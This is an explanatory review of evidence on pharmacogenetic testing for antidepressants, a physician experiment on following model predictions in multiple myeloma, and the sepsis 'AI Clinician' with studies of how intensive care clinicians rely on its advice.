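*Does pharmacogenetic testing optimize antidepressant effectiveness in major depressive disorder* (Minelli, Barlati and colleagues, 2025) describes how an Italian team turned genetic variants into a report. The laboratory read the variants from a cheek swab, and software used a published translation table to combine them into a metaboliser type. The team then applied rules from two expert groups, the Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium (CPIC) and its Dutch counterpart. The report marked each antidepressant green for "use as directed", yellow for caution or red for extreme caution, and gave a short reason, such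 as a risk of toxicity.

A report like this doesn't need a learned model. When it follows a public rule, its explanation is faithful because the gene it lists did lead to the warning, and a doctor can look up the rule.

Many commercial reports are harder to check. GeneSight, a test sold by the American company Myriad Genetics, combines variants in eight genes that affect drug levels and four that may affect how the body responds to the drug. The company's own algorithm uses this combination to assign each drug to a category. The doctor sees the genes but can't work out how the algorithm used them to assign the category.

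Some genes in such panels also have weaker support than the genes for liver enzymes. According to *Pharmaco-multiomics in major depressive disorder*, a September 2026 review, CPIC does not support using SLC6A4 or HTR2A, two serotonin-related genes, to choose an antidepressant. The Italian panel included both. The review also warns that a sound link between one gene and one drug does not prove that a commercial ranking of many drugs is useful.

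Public guidelines also change. CPIC's 2015 guideline linked sertraline to the gene CYP2C19 alone, and its 2023 update added CYP2B6. *Comparing commercial pharmacogenetic testing results and recommendations for antidepressants* notes that companies have no standard deadline for updating their algorithms, so a patient's report can be out of date.

### What the report changed in PRIME Care

PRIME Care, reported in *Effect of Pharmacogenomic Testing for Drug-Gene Interactions on Medication Selection and Remission* (Oslin, Lynch and colleagues, 2022), is the largest trial of such a test in depression. It enrolled 1,944 patients at 22 medical centres for American veterans. All were about to start or switch an antidepressant. Their clinicians received the GeneSight results either within a few days or after 24 weeks, and could prescribe what they liked.

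The team counted how often the prescribed drug had a predicted "drug-gene interaction", meaning the test flagged a possible problem with that drug for that patient. They considered a patient to be in remission if she scored 5 or less on a 27-point questionnaire about depressive symptoms.

| | Results within days | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed a drug with no predicted interaction | 59.3% | 25.7% |
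| Moderate interaction | 30.0% | 54.6% |
| Substantial interaction | 10.7% | 19.7% |
| In remission at 12 weeks | 16.5% | 11.2% |
| In remission at 24 weeks | 17.2% | 16.0% |

The first three rows cover only patients who received a prescription within 30 days. Among everyone in the trial, 45% of the tested group and 18% of the usual-care group got a drug with no predicted interaction. So for every 100 patients, the test report led to about 27 more prescriptions for such a drug. It was associated with about 3 more patients in remission, averaged over the 24 weeks, and by the end the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

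An explanation based on genetic markers can evidently change what doctors prescribe much more than it changes how patients fare. The prescribing result measures how much clinicians relied on the test, since GeneSight's own flags determined which prescriptions counted as successes. Clinicians avoided the flagged drugs, and would have done so even if the flags were meaningless. They also had help from the researchers, who taught them about the test with videos, talks and individual consultations.

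Oslin and colleagues reasonably suggest that the benefit was small because many patients had no more than a moderate predicted interaction, so the report gave their doctors nothing useful to act on. Only about 9 in 100 patients avoided a substantial interaction because of the test. That small share also makes the 3 extra remissions per 100 patients hard to attribute to better-matched drugs. If avoiding substantial interactions were the only cause, it would have to produce a remission in about one in three of those 9 patients, yet only about one in six of all tested patients were in remission at the end.

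Avoiding moderate interactions may also have helped. Expectations may have contributed too, because patients and clinicians knew who had received the results, and remission was measured from patients' own answers. In the first 30 days, 75% of the tested group received any antidepressant, compared with 69% of the comparison group, which could have helped some patients recover sooner.

### Trials and pooled results since PRIME Care

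Blinding patients removes much of the effect of their expectations. The Italian trial, PANDORA, blinded both the raters and the 268 patients, whose previous antidepressant had failed or caused intolerable side effects. After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by 47.7% in the tested group and 45.4% in the other. Remission was slightly lower with testing, at 37.6% against 41.4%. Neither difference was significant.

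Minelli and colleagues did find a benefit at eight weeks in the more severely depressed half of their patients. By these patients' own ratings, 53.6% responded (their symptoms fell by at least half) with testing and 27.7% without. The raters' assessments showed no significant difference in response, and the difference in patients' ratings had disappeared by 12 weeks. With so many scales, time points and subgroups, a few favourable results are likely even if the test does nothing, so this benefit needs to be tested in a separate trial.

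*Psychiatric pharmacogenomics*, a review from April 2026, nevertheless lists PANDORA among the trials that reported improvements in response or remission, which would mislead a doctor who relied on it about the trial's overall result.

An American trial dealt with the objection that most patients have nothing to gain from the test. In *Genotype-Guided Antidepressant Prescribing for Patients With Depression*, Blake, Hines and colleagues (2026) enrolled 1,460 adults and children but based their main analysis on the 692 for whom guidelines recommended a different SSRI or dose because of their genes. The trial used public rules instead of a company's algorithm, according to Vanderbilt Health (2026), which helped lead it. Prescribers received alerts in the electronic record, a note with recommendations, and advice from pharmacists.

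At three months, depression scores had fallen by 4.3 points with testing and 4.0 without, and neither this difference nor the difference in side effects was significant. The side-effect result is disappointing because the test's clearest use is to prevent excessive drug levels, but a small trial can easily miss rare harms such as heart rhythm problems. At six months, 48.3% of the tested group were in remission, compared with 39.4% of the others.

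The six-month benefit would be worthwhile if it is real. Josh Peterson, one of the trial's leaders, told Vanderbilt Health that it should encourage wider interest and longer studies. But it was a secondary outcome, and its timing doesn't match PRIME Care, where the benefit peaked at 12 weeks and had faded by 24. In this trial, the benefit was absent at three months and appeared at six. If better drug levels explained the benefit in both trials, the timing should be more similar.

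Pooled results are more favourable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of pharmacogenomics testing guiding on clinical outcomes in major depressive disorder*, combined 11 trials with 5,347 patients and found an odds ratio of 1.32 for response at eight weeks. If 30% of patients respond with usual care, that corresponds to about 36% with testing. *Risk-managed antidepressant prescribing in primary care mental health* (2026), which also covers meta-analyses from 2025, calls the evidence "real—but modest". The pooled trials used different tests in different kinds of patients, and combining unblinded trials does not remove the effect of expectation.

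### Guideline bodies, the regulator and the case for testing

In 2018, a workgroup of the American Psychiatric Association found too little evidence to support widespread use of genetic tests to guide depression treatment, according to Psychiatric News (2024). *Pharmacogenomic Clinical Support Tools for the Treatment of Depression*, by Baum, Widge and colleagues, updated that review with trials published from 2017 to 2022. Only three of the eleven new trials succeeded on their main outcome, and the workgroup did not change its position.

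The American drug regulator, the FDA, warned in 2018 about tests that claim to predict a patient's response to specific medicines, and later contacted several firms that sold them. It feared that patients would change their doses because of the results and get worse. In a notice quoted in RAPS's *FDA warns against use of unapproved genetic tests*, the FDA said that it had not reviewed many of these claims. Yet it also publishes the limit on citalopram for poor metabolisers. These positions are compatible because setting a safe dose for one drug requires much less evidence than ranking all the antidepressants a patient might take.

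CPIC mainly advises doctors on how to use genetic test results they already have. Its advice leaves open whether they should order the test, so it isn't an endorsement of testing.

Supporters of testing reply that the original PRIME Care analysis understated the benefit. Hain, Del Tredici and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the trial in *Persistent benefit of pharmacogenomic testing on initial remission and response rates*, measuring how soon each patient first reached remission. Among patients not yet in remission, those in the tested group reached it at a 27% higher rate than those in usual care, and the researchers found no sign that this advantage changed over the 24 weeks. They argue that the original analysis, by counting remissions at each visit, mixed first remissions with relapses and later remissions.

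Both analyses can be right. The tested patients may have recovered sooner, and then some may have relapsed while more patients in usual care recovered. Reaching remission a month or two earlier would matter a great deal to someone with depression. But the new analysis doesn't cover what happened after the first remission, so it can't show that patients *stayed* well longer. The trial data also have the same lack of blinding, and employees of Myriad, which sells the test, helped to write the new analysis.

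Oslin, who led the trial and co-wrote the reanalysis, told The Hospitalist (2022) that the tests can help clinicians rethink their choice of antidepressant, but that clinicians should not expect every patient to benefit. He and his colleagues add that the main drawback is cost.

Doctors could also do harm by taking a warning too literally. Suppose a man has been well on an antidepressant for a year, without side effects, and a new genetic report marks it red. Switching him for that reason could bring back his depression. His recovery is better evidence of how the drug works for him than a prediction from his genes. *Beyond Genotype* advises that a later genetic result alone may not justify changing a stable, effective and well-tolerated dose.

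## A myeloma experiment in which the prediction contradicts the trial

The genetic tests for antidepressants mostly predict how much of a drug will reach the blood. A model that combines a tumour's genetic changes with the rest of a patient's record can also predict that the patient won't benefit from a drug, even one that did better than the comparison treatment in a randomised trial. The doctor then has a trial result, which is a fair comparison but gives only the average effect, and a prediction for this patient, which may be wrong.

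In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) put 32 physicians in that position. The simulated patients had multiple myeloma, a cancer of antibody-producing cells in the bone marrow. Drug companies have developed new myeloma drugs so quickly that few trials compare them directly, according to *Shaping the future of multiple myeloma with artificial intelligence and digital twins*. Hussain and colleagues cite registry studies in which about 40% of patients would not have qualified for the trials that supported their own treatment.

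### Twelve versions of one patient

Every case described the same 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed myeloma. Four details varied, and each controlled one part of the evidence.

| Detail | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Daily life | Independent, so he fits the trial | Needs a lot of help at home, so he does not |
| Kidney disease | No, so the training data include patients like him | Yes, so they do not |
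| Genetic changes in the tumour | Normal risk, so the model predicts a benefit from the trial's drug | High risk, so it predicts none |
| Chronic lung disease | No, so it predicts side effects like those in the trial | Yes, so it predicts worse side effects with one of the drugs |

The physicians chose between two treatments known only as "red" and "blue". In the trial, red always gave longer progression-free survival, the time a patient lives before the cancer gets worse, with similar side effects. The rest of the information followed in a fixed order:

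1. The physicians saw the trial's survival curves and side effects.
2. They saw the model's curves and side effects for this patient. The model made no recommendation, because earlier research had found that direct instructions bias users more than descriptions do.
3. They learned whether the training data included patients like this one, and how accurate the model had been on patients from other institutions.
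4. In three scenarios, they also learned whether the model could reproduce the trial's result when the researchers applied it to the records of similar patients.

At each step, the physicians chose a treatment and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10. From the second step on, they also rated the model's reliability.

### Choices before and after the prediction

Four of the twelve scenarios, labelled A, C, D and K, show the main pattern.

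| Scenario | Fits the trial and the training data | Prediction for red | Chose red after the trial | After the prediction | After the quality information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both | Longer survival, similar side effects | 32 | 32 | 30 |
| C | Both | No benefit, similar side effects | 32 | 11 | 10 |
| D | Both | No benefit, worse side effects | 32 | 4 | 3 |
| K | Neither | No benefit, similar side effects | 25 | 2 | 3 |

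In scenario A, the prediction agreed with the trial, and every physician stayed with red until two switched to blue after reading about the model's quality. Average confidence ended at 7.84, the highest of any scenario.

In C, 21 of the 32 physicians (66%) abandoned the trial's drug, and in D, 28 did (88%). They knew nothing then about how the model worked or how accurate it was. Their confidence fell from 7.22 to 6.28 in C and from 7.28 to 6.28 in D. Many therefore changed the treatment while feeling less sure of their choice.

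The man in K was frail, had kidney disease and high-risk genetic changes, and would not have qualified for the trial. Seven physicians chose blue from the start. The prediction led another 23 to switch from red to blue, which is 72% of the whole group and 92% of those who had chosen red. The physicians then learned that the model's training data contained no patients like him. Only three changed their choice after that, and the totals imply that two returned to red and one switched away from it. Average confidence fell from 6.38 to 5.53, and their rating of the model's reliability fell from 5.59 to 4.75.

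The switches in C, D and K remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons, but the fall in confidence in K does not.

### How physicians used the quality information

According to the paper's abstract, physicians consistently rated the model as more reliable after they learned how the researchers had trained and validated it. That was true only in the eight scenarios where the training data included similar patients. In C, for example, the rating rose from 5.88 to 6.59. The rating fell in all four scenarios without such patients, most sharply in L, from 5.50 to 3.94, so the physicians evidently distinguished between favorable and unfavorable information about the model.

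The quality information changed the physicians' ratings more than their choices. Across all twelve scenarios, the prediction changed 154 of 384 treatment choices and the quality information changed 40. Of those 40 changes, 25 were in the four scenarios with a poor fit. The physicians later rated how much the information on training data had affected their decisions or confidence at an average of 6.6 out of 10.

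An earlier version of the paper reports that most physicians could describe the test in the fourth step in their own words, and gives "Verifying reproducibility" as an example of a correct answer. The current version reports that 20 of the 32 could not. Stricter marking may explain the difference, since "Verifying reproducibility" doesn't mention the trial. The researchers asked the physicians to describe only this test, so nobody knows how many understood the rest of the quality information.

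The test affected physicians' confidence whether or not they understood it. In scenario E, where the man was too frail for the trial but the model's data included similar patients, average confidence was 7.16 before the test. It rose to 7.56 when physicians read that the model had reproduced the trial's result, and fell to 5.81 when they read that it had failed to. Hardly anyone changed the treatment, but the model and the trial both favoured red in E, so a physician who stopped believing the model could still choose red because of the trial. In C, where the model and the trial disagreed, physicians saw only a successful test. The experiment therefore never paired a failed test with a prediction that contradicted the trial, which is the case where a failed test would matter most.

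Even a successful test can't settle a disagreement like the one in C. Suppose red adds 12 months on average and a third of patients have high-risk changes. One model could predict no gain for those patients and 18 months for everyone else, while another predicts 24 months for them and 6 for everyone else. Both average 12 months, so both would reproduce the trial, but they would lead to opposite advice about which patients need red most.

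### What an accuracy of 0.91 leaves out

The accuracy figure in the third step, a concordance index (c-index) of 0.91, has a similar weakness. The c-index is the share of patient pairs in which the patient with the worse prediction got worse first. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A real myeloma model is unlikely to reach 0.91. The one in *Genomic Classification and Individualized Prognosis in Multiple Myeloma*, which combines genetic, clinical and treatment data, has a c-index of 0.726 for overall survival and 0.687 for survival without relapse or a similar event. *The past, present, and future of myeloma staging and risk prognostication* reports 0.7 for another genetic score. The physicians in the experiment were judging an unusually good model, so some of the trust they kept in it after the third step was reasonable.

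But a c-index measures how well a model ranks patients, not how well it compares drugs. Hussain and colleagues described one survival model for patients on red and another for patients on blue, each with a c-index of 0.91. The predicted benefit is the difference between the two models' predictions. If red adds 12 months, but the red model predicts 12 months too few for every patient, the model still ranks those patients equally well. Its c-index therefore stays at 0.91, while the predicted benefit of red is zero.

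In *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2025) found that this is a practical problem too. They tested 17 methods of predicting whom aspirin would help, using two trials of aspirin after a stroke with about 40,000 patients in total. In one analysis, they built a model from two-thirds of a trial's patients and checked it on the remaining third. Among the patients used to build the model, those predicted to be harmed by aspirin did worse on it, and those predicted to benefit did better. This pattern disappeared among the remaining patients. None of the 17 methods made reliable predictions for new patients, even when those patients came from the same trial.

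Aspirin may help most stroke patients by a similar small amount, so there may be little variation for the methods to detect. Roblin and Cournède (2025), in *Evaluation of machine-learning models to measure individualized treatment effects*, were more optimistic after testing flexible methods on simulated data and three cancer trials. The methods often outperformed a simpler linear method, and they concluded that flexible methods can estimate differences in benefit when researchers expect strong interactions between treatment and patient characteristics. A doctor likewise needs some reason to expect such a difference before she believes a model that predicts one.

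The c-for-benefit, which Roblin and Cournède used, would have given the physicians more information than the c-index did. It pairs similar patients who received different treatments and tests whether pairs with a larger predicted benefit also had a larger difference in outcome.

### Whether high-risk changes cancel a drug's benefit

In the experiment, high-risk genetic changes removed the predicted benefit of red. Real high-risk changes do shorten the time before myeloma gets worse, but they can do so on both drugs without changing which drug is better. Minoccheri, Tesic and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Treatment Personalization in Clinical Trials*, recommend checking whether using such a feature to choose treatment would improve patients' outcomes, partly because this helps distinguish features that predict the course of a disease from those that alter a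 treatment's effect.

The best real evidence on myeloma mostly points to the first kind. *A pooled analysis of outcomes according to cytogenetic abnormalities* combined trials of the drug ixazomib. The drug lengthened median progression-free survival from 13.2 to 17.8 months in high-risk patients and from 17.6 to 26.3 months in the others. High-risk patients gained fewer months, but the drug lowered the rate of progression or death by a similar proportion in both groups, 26% in high-risk patients and 30% in the others.

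SWOG S0777, a trial that added bortezomib to two standard myeloma drugs, is closer to the choice in the experiment. *Longer term follow-up of the randomized phase III trial SWOG S0777* (Durie, Hoering and colleagues, 2020) reports a median progression-free survival of 41 months with bortezomib and 29 months without. The gap was larger among high-risk patients, at 38 months against 16 (*Newly Diagnosed High-Risk Multiple Myeloma*), but with so few patients the larger gap could be due to chance. *First-Line treatment for transplant-ineligible newly diagnosed multiple myeloma* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) had only 6 and 11 high-risk patients from this trial for its comparison of treatments.

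A haematologist who knew these results would have good reason to doubt a model that predicted no benefit from bortezomib because of high-risk changes. She couldn't rule out the prediction, since results from small groups can mislead in either direction. She might still prefer the weaker treatment for a frail man because of bortezomib's side effects. Severe nerve problems affected 35% of patients who received bortezomib and 11% of the others.

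### When a switch would be reasonable

The case for following a prediction over a trial is strongest when the patient falls outside the trial but resembles the people in the training data. In scenarios G and H, the man was too frail for the trial, and the model had been trained on similar patients. After seeing the prediction, 18 and 23 physicians respectively switched to blue, and by the end 27 and 31 had chosen it. Most of them chose it before they knew about the training data, which later supported their choice.

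When the patient fits both, as in C and D, the trial deserves more weight because it assigned the drugs at random. The model learned from ordinary records, where doctors had chosen the treatment. Hussain and colleagues told the physicians that similar patients in those records had been equally likely to receive either drug. This makes the comparison fairer, but the doctors may still have based their choices on something the records left out. Before switching, a physician would want to see how high-risk patients had done in the trial.

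In K, applying either the trial or the prediction to the man requires extrapolation. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) criticises doctors for extrapolating from trials on untenable assumptions, and also for accepting machine-learning predictions that have no basis in statistical theory. The man's kidney disease makes the prediction especially doubtful, because diseased kidneys can change how the body handles a drug, and the model's training data included no such patients.

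There is a further difficulty with the switches in C and K. The model predicted that red had no advantage, which is not the same as predicting that blue was better. If p is the probability that the prediction is right, and the trial's result otherwise applies with a benefit of 12 months, then

expected gain from red = (1 − p) × 12 months

A physician who is 80% sure of the prediction should still expect red to add 2.4 months. Blue is the better choice only if it is easier to tolerate or has some other advantage. In D the model predicted worse side effects with red, so switching to blue made sense for anyone who believed the prediction. In C and K the predicted side effects were similar, but most physicians still switched. Some may have reacted to small differences on the screen. One resident who discussed K afterwards thought blue offered equal survival with "potentially lower adverse events".

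### Automation bias or caution

Hussain and colleagues link these results to automation bias. The speed of the switches supports this interpretation, as does an experienced specialist's comment about the prediction in K, "I take it at face value, assume it's a perfect model".

The physicians' refusal to switch back in K is weaker evidence, because they may have wanted the gentler drug. Several described red as the more aggressive treatment. In the other three scenarios where the patient fitted neither source, the prediction had moved physicians towards red, but learning about the training data moved them towards blue. The number choosing red fell from 29 to 24 in I, from 28 to 22 in J and from 27 to 18 in L. Physicians who simply deferred to the model would have stayed with red. A preference for the milder treatment when the evidence is poor would explain these shifts, and also why physicians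 in K, nearly all of whom had already chosen blue, stayed with it.

To separate these explanations, researchers could show the same curves to a second group and attribute them to a colleague or a registry study. If just as many physicians switched, the cause would be respect for personalised evidence in general rather than for machines. The experiment had no correct answers, since the researchers invented the patients and the outcomes. It can measure how far a prediction moves physicians away from a trial, but not how often they were wrong to follow the prediction.

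Six of the physicians later worked through K again, thinking aloud with a researcher present. All six chose blue after the prediction, but four went back to red after learning about the training data, compared with about two of 30 in the main experiment. Hussain and colleagues suspect that being observed changed their behaviour. The interviewers had also prepared a question about using a model's predictions for a patient who didn't fit, which would draw anyone's attention to the problem. Having to explain a choice to someone else may be a better safeguard than a written warning, though six interviews are too few to establish that.

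The doctors interviewed also read the same warning differently. Two residents lowered their reliability rating to 3. A fellow called the warning "a disclaimer and not a big deal" and liked the model's honesty. Another fellow raised his rating from 7 to 8 and went back to red anyway.

### Who took part and what they could not know

The researchers invited 284 physicians and 32 took part, a response rate of 11.3%. Half were residents in internal medicine, who don't normally choose myeloma treatment by themselves, and only three were fully trained specialists. All were under 40. They took part between January and April 2023 for a $50 gift card, according to a conference abstract by Lam, Hussain and colleagues (2023) that gives early results from the same experiment. Volunteers for a study like this may be unusually interested in machine learning.

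Hiding the drugs' names probably mattered more. It kept the physicians' prior opinions of the drugs out of the results, but it also removed their best way of checking the prediction. In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, prescribers knew every drug and often kept their own choice even when the advice was right. A haematologist deciding whether to prescribe bortezomib would remember her own patients and the trials in high-risk disease, and would probably be harder to persuade than someone choosing between two drugs shown only as colours. The results are more relevant to a new drug that she has never prescribed.

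The fixed order of the information may also have weakened the quality warning. By the time the physicians read that the model's training data included no patients like the man in K, 30 of them had already chosen blue, so acting on the warning meant reversing that choice. A system could show the warning before the prediction, or withhold the prediction when the training data contain no similar patients. Hussain and colleagues did not test either arrangement.

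## Unusual treatment advice for sepsis in intensive care

In the myeloma experiment, physicians could compare the model's prediction with a randomised trial. Doctors treating sepsis in intensive care often have no trial that settles their next decision, which they have to make again every few hours. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure falls, and the organs may get too little blood.

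Doctors can give intravenous fluid to fill the blood vessels or vasopressors, such as norepinephrine, to narrow them. Excess fluid collects in the lungs and tissues, and too much vasopressor can cut blood flow to parts of the body. Doctors usually give about 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight and add a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low. Practice varies widely beyond that, and software that recommends less fluid and an earlier vasopressor is giving unconventional advice.

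### How the AI Clinician learned from past patients

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It uses reinforcement learning, a method for finding the actions that lead to the best long-term result. Programs usually learn this way by trial and error, but the AI Clinician could not experiment on patients, so it learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital.

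The team divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and sorted the steps into 750 groups, called states, using 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Each of the 25 possible actions combined one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The reward was given at the end and was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

The program counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each action. From those counts it calculated the value of every action:

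Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × V(s′)]

Here T is the share of patients in state s who moved to state s′ after action a, R is any reward for reaching s′, and V is the value of being in s′ if the best treatment follows. The factor 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. The sum covers all the states a patient could reach.

Suppose that patients with low blood pressure move either to a stable state valued at 80 or to a worse state valued at 10, with no immediate reward. If 70% become stable after more fluid, giving fluid is worth 0.99 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10) = 58.4. If 80% become stable after a small dose of vasopressor, giving the vasopressor is worth 65.3, so the system recommends it. A policy is the set of these choices, one for each state.

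The team then applied the policy to the records of 79,073 admissions at other American hospitals. On average it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Those patients had received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30%.

### Good and bad reasons for departing from practice

The AI Clinician's policy could be right, because its reward depends on survival at 90 days, whereas a doctor watching the monitor may keep giving fluid to raise the blood pressure now, even if the fluid harms the patient later. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) also cites a randomised trial in which earlier vasopressor treatment controlled shock more often. The trial supports the general direction of the advice, although it did not test the system.

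The policy could also reflect confounding, as with asthma and pneumonia. Suppose two patients have the same measurements, but one looks grey and confused. Her doctor gives her a vasopressor, and she dies. The record contains her measurements and the dose but not how she looked, so the program learns that the vasopressor was dangerous. Conversely, if doctors give small doses mainly to patients who are already recovering, small doses will look protective.

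Sparse data are another problem. The 750 states and 25 actions make 18,750 combinations. The training records covered 13,666 patients with about 14 steps each, or roughly ten steps per combination if spread evenly. The team therefore excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time, which Komorowski and colleagues present as evidence of safety. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less. In an average state, which contains about 260 steps, 5% is only 13 past decisions, so a few unusual patients could easily change the recommendation.

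### The published criticism and the reply

Much of the dispute over the AI Clinician concerns how the team scored it. No doctor had treated patients by its policy, so the team used weighted importance sampling, which gives past patients more weight the more closely their treatment matched the policy. On a scale from −100 to 100, the AI policy scored 84.5 and the doctors' actual treatment scored 56.9.

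Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, objected that a policy of giving nobody any drug also beat the doctors in most runs. Komorowski's team replied that, when evaluating this policy, the method discards everyone who received a drug and keeps only the healthiest patients. They argued that if the same bias had favoured the AI policy, the system would have recommended no treatment in most cases, which it did not do.

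The reply explains the absurd result, but it also confirms that a policy can score well because of which patients remain in the calculation. The argument about the recommendations is also weak, because the program derived them from the value formula above and the team used the score mainly to pick the best of 500 versions. A biased score could therefore exaggerate the policy's benefit without causing the policy to recommend no treatment.

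The critics also worried that the system would give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that experts remain uncertain about when to start vasopressors and which measurements to aim for, but conceded that this first model could have learned some incorrect decisions. Jeter's team also argued that nearly two-thirds of the patients had received no vasopressor and so did not need the system. Komorowski's team replied that this treats doctors' current practice as the gold standard, which is a fair point, since the system is meant to improve on that practice. Komorowski's team was also right that the critics had not reproduced its work. Jeter's team had built its own model from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluid and vasopressors, which leaves out the decision about whether to start either treatment.

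The original paper also found that patients whose doses were closest to the recommended ones had the lowest death rate, but this result is less impressive than it looks. As noted in the reply, the analysis averaged each patient's doses over time, so someone who got a litre too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. Patients who needed little treatment may also have been easier to match. The reply describes the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that was nowhere near ready for clinical use.

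### Twenty-four clinicians and four disputed recommendations

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer records and tested it with 24 intensive care clinicians at an American hospital system. Each clinician thought aloud while making decisions about four real patients from the records. The researchers chose moments when the AI's recommendation differed from what doctors had most often done for similar patients.

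The clinicians decided about the first patient without the AI. For the second, they saw a sentence with the recommended doses. For the third, they also saw a feature explanation, and for the fourth, a chart that ranked five treatments by the model's score and showed how often doctors had chosen each.

On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the feature explanation than with the sentence alone, but the explanation hardly affected their decisions. They chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with either display, compared with 33% when they had not seen its advice. Familiarity may account for part of the higher rating, because clinicians always saw the explanation after the sentence alone.

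Another problem was that the feature explanation showed why the software had placed a patient in a particular state, not why a treatment was best for that state. One clinician asked why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood would lead to fluids rather than vasopressors, and rejected the advice. Even a faithful list of the patient's features could not have explained that choice.

The researchers identified four patterns in the recordings. The table shows how many decisions the AI did not influence and how many decisions clinicians changed completely to match the AI.

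| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions with AI advice | Not influenced | Whole recommendation adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore: kept to their own assessment | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Negotiate: took some parts and left others | 12 | 36 | 18 | 6 |
| Consider: accepted all of it or none | 3 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Trust: always accepted at least a part | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Seniority did not explain the differences. Both clinicians in the "trust" group were attending physicians, the most senior grade, but so were five of the seven in the "ignore" group.

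### Taking part of a recommendation

One clinician at first agreed with the AI to start a woman on a vasopressor, then reread her record, noticed that she had received no fluid, and decided to give a little fluid too. Another thought a recommended vasopressor dose was reasonable but wanted to try fluid first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. A third was happy to use the AI's exact fluid amount when they agreed with its overall plan, because that left one less decision to make.

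Sivaraman and colleagues regard this kind of negotiation as the closest to appropriate reliance when nobody knows the right answer. It lets clinicians use what they know about the patient, but the model estimated the value of each pair of doses together. Its estimate for a vasopressor without extra fluid therefore does not apply to the same vasopressor with extra fluid. A clinician who takes one dose from the AI's plan and the other from her own may end up with a treatment that neither she nor the AI would have chosen. The chart of alternatives could help if it included the mixed plan.

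Some advice looked strange for a purely technical reason. The team had divided fluid doses into five levels that each covered a similar number of past treatment steps. Because patients had received little fluid in most steps, the third level was only 75 millilitres over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Clinicians had good reason to doubt such a dose, but its size was little indication of whether the patient needed fluid at all.

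### The evidence clinicians asked for

Eleven of the 24 clinicians wanted more bedside information, usually from an ultrasound scan or from raising the patient's legs. Raising the legs sends blood back towards the heart and shows whether extra fluid is likely to help. One clinician said they would use these tests to settle a disagreement with the AI about the amount of fluid. Testing is a sensible response to unusual advice because it provides information that neither the model nor its explanation contains.

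Clinicians also wanted evidence about the system as a whole. Several suggested a randomised trial, and one mentioned publication in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Another would have trusted the system if it had matched their own decisions 95% of the time. Eight expected it to follow the guidelines. The system would fail either of these last two standards by giving the kind of advice that could improve on current practice.

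The chart of alternatives had a similar effect on one clinician, who had planned to restart a vasopressor but gave fluid instead after seeing how few doctors had restarted one. Others distrusted the figures because they thought less experienced doctors often make the same mistakes. Showing how common a treatment is helps doctors recognise a recommendation based on few cases, but it also discourages them from following a correct but unusual one.

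### Whether an explanation changed the dose

The London team behind the AI Clinician measured more directly how it influenced prescriptions. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 written cases from a set of 24. For each case, they saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a feature explanation.

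| Information shown | Average difference in fluid from no advice (ml per hour) | Average difference in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The explanation did not measurably increase the effect of the advice. Both AI conditions differed significantly from no advice, while seeing other doctors' doses did not. These figures overstate the effect of the advice because they count a change in either direction as positive, so ordinary variation between doctors also produces a difference. They also don't show that doctors defer to AI more than to colleagues, since the colleagues' doses were real and differed from the AI's.

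Neither doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were nor their general attitude to AI predicted how closely their prescriptions followed the advice. Trainees rated the explanations' usefulness at 2.22 out of 5, and senior doctors rated it at 1.97.

Nagendran and colleagues offer several reasons why the explanation made no difference. The advice alone may already have had all the influence it could have, or the list of features may have been too basic. Some doctors also found the listed features physiologically implausible. This is a particular problem for unusual advice, because if a model finds a pattern that doctors have never noticed, an accurate explanation of it will probably look odd to them too.

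The experiment had no right answers, so it measured influence and not appropriate reliance.

### Safe and unsafe advice beside a simulated patient

In a later experiment, reported in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, the same team (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) put 19 intensive care physicians in a simulation room with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each physician examined the patient and chose doses for the next hour. A screen then showed a safe or deliberately unsafe recommendation with four explanations, and the physician could change the prescription. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the physician looked.

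The explanations listed the important features, similar patients from the training data, predicted mortality, and the difference in value between treatments. If explanations help doctors catch bad advice, one would expect doctors to study them more closely when the advice is unsafe.

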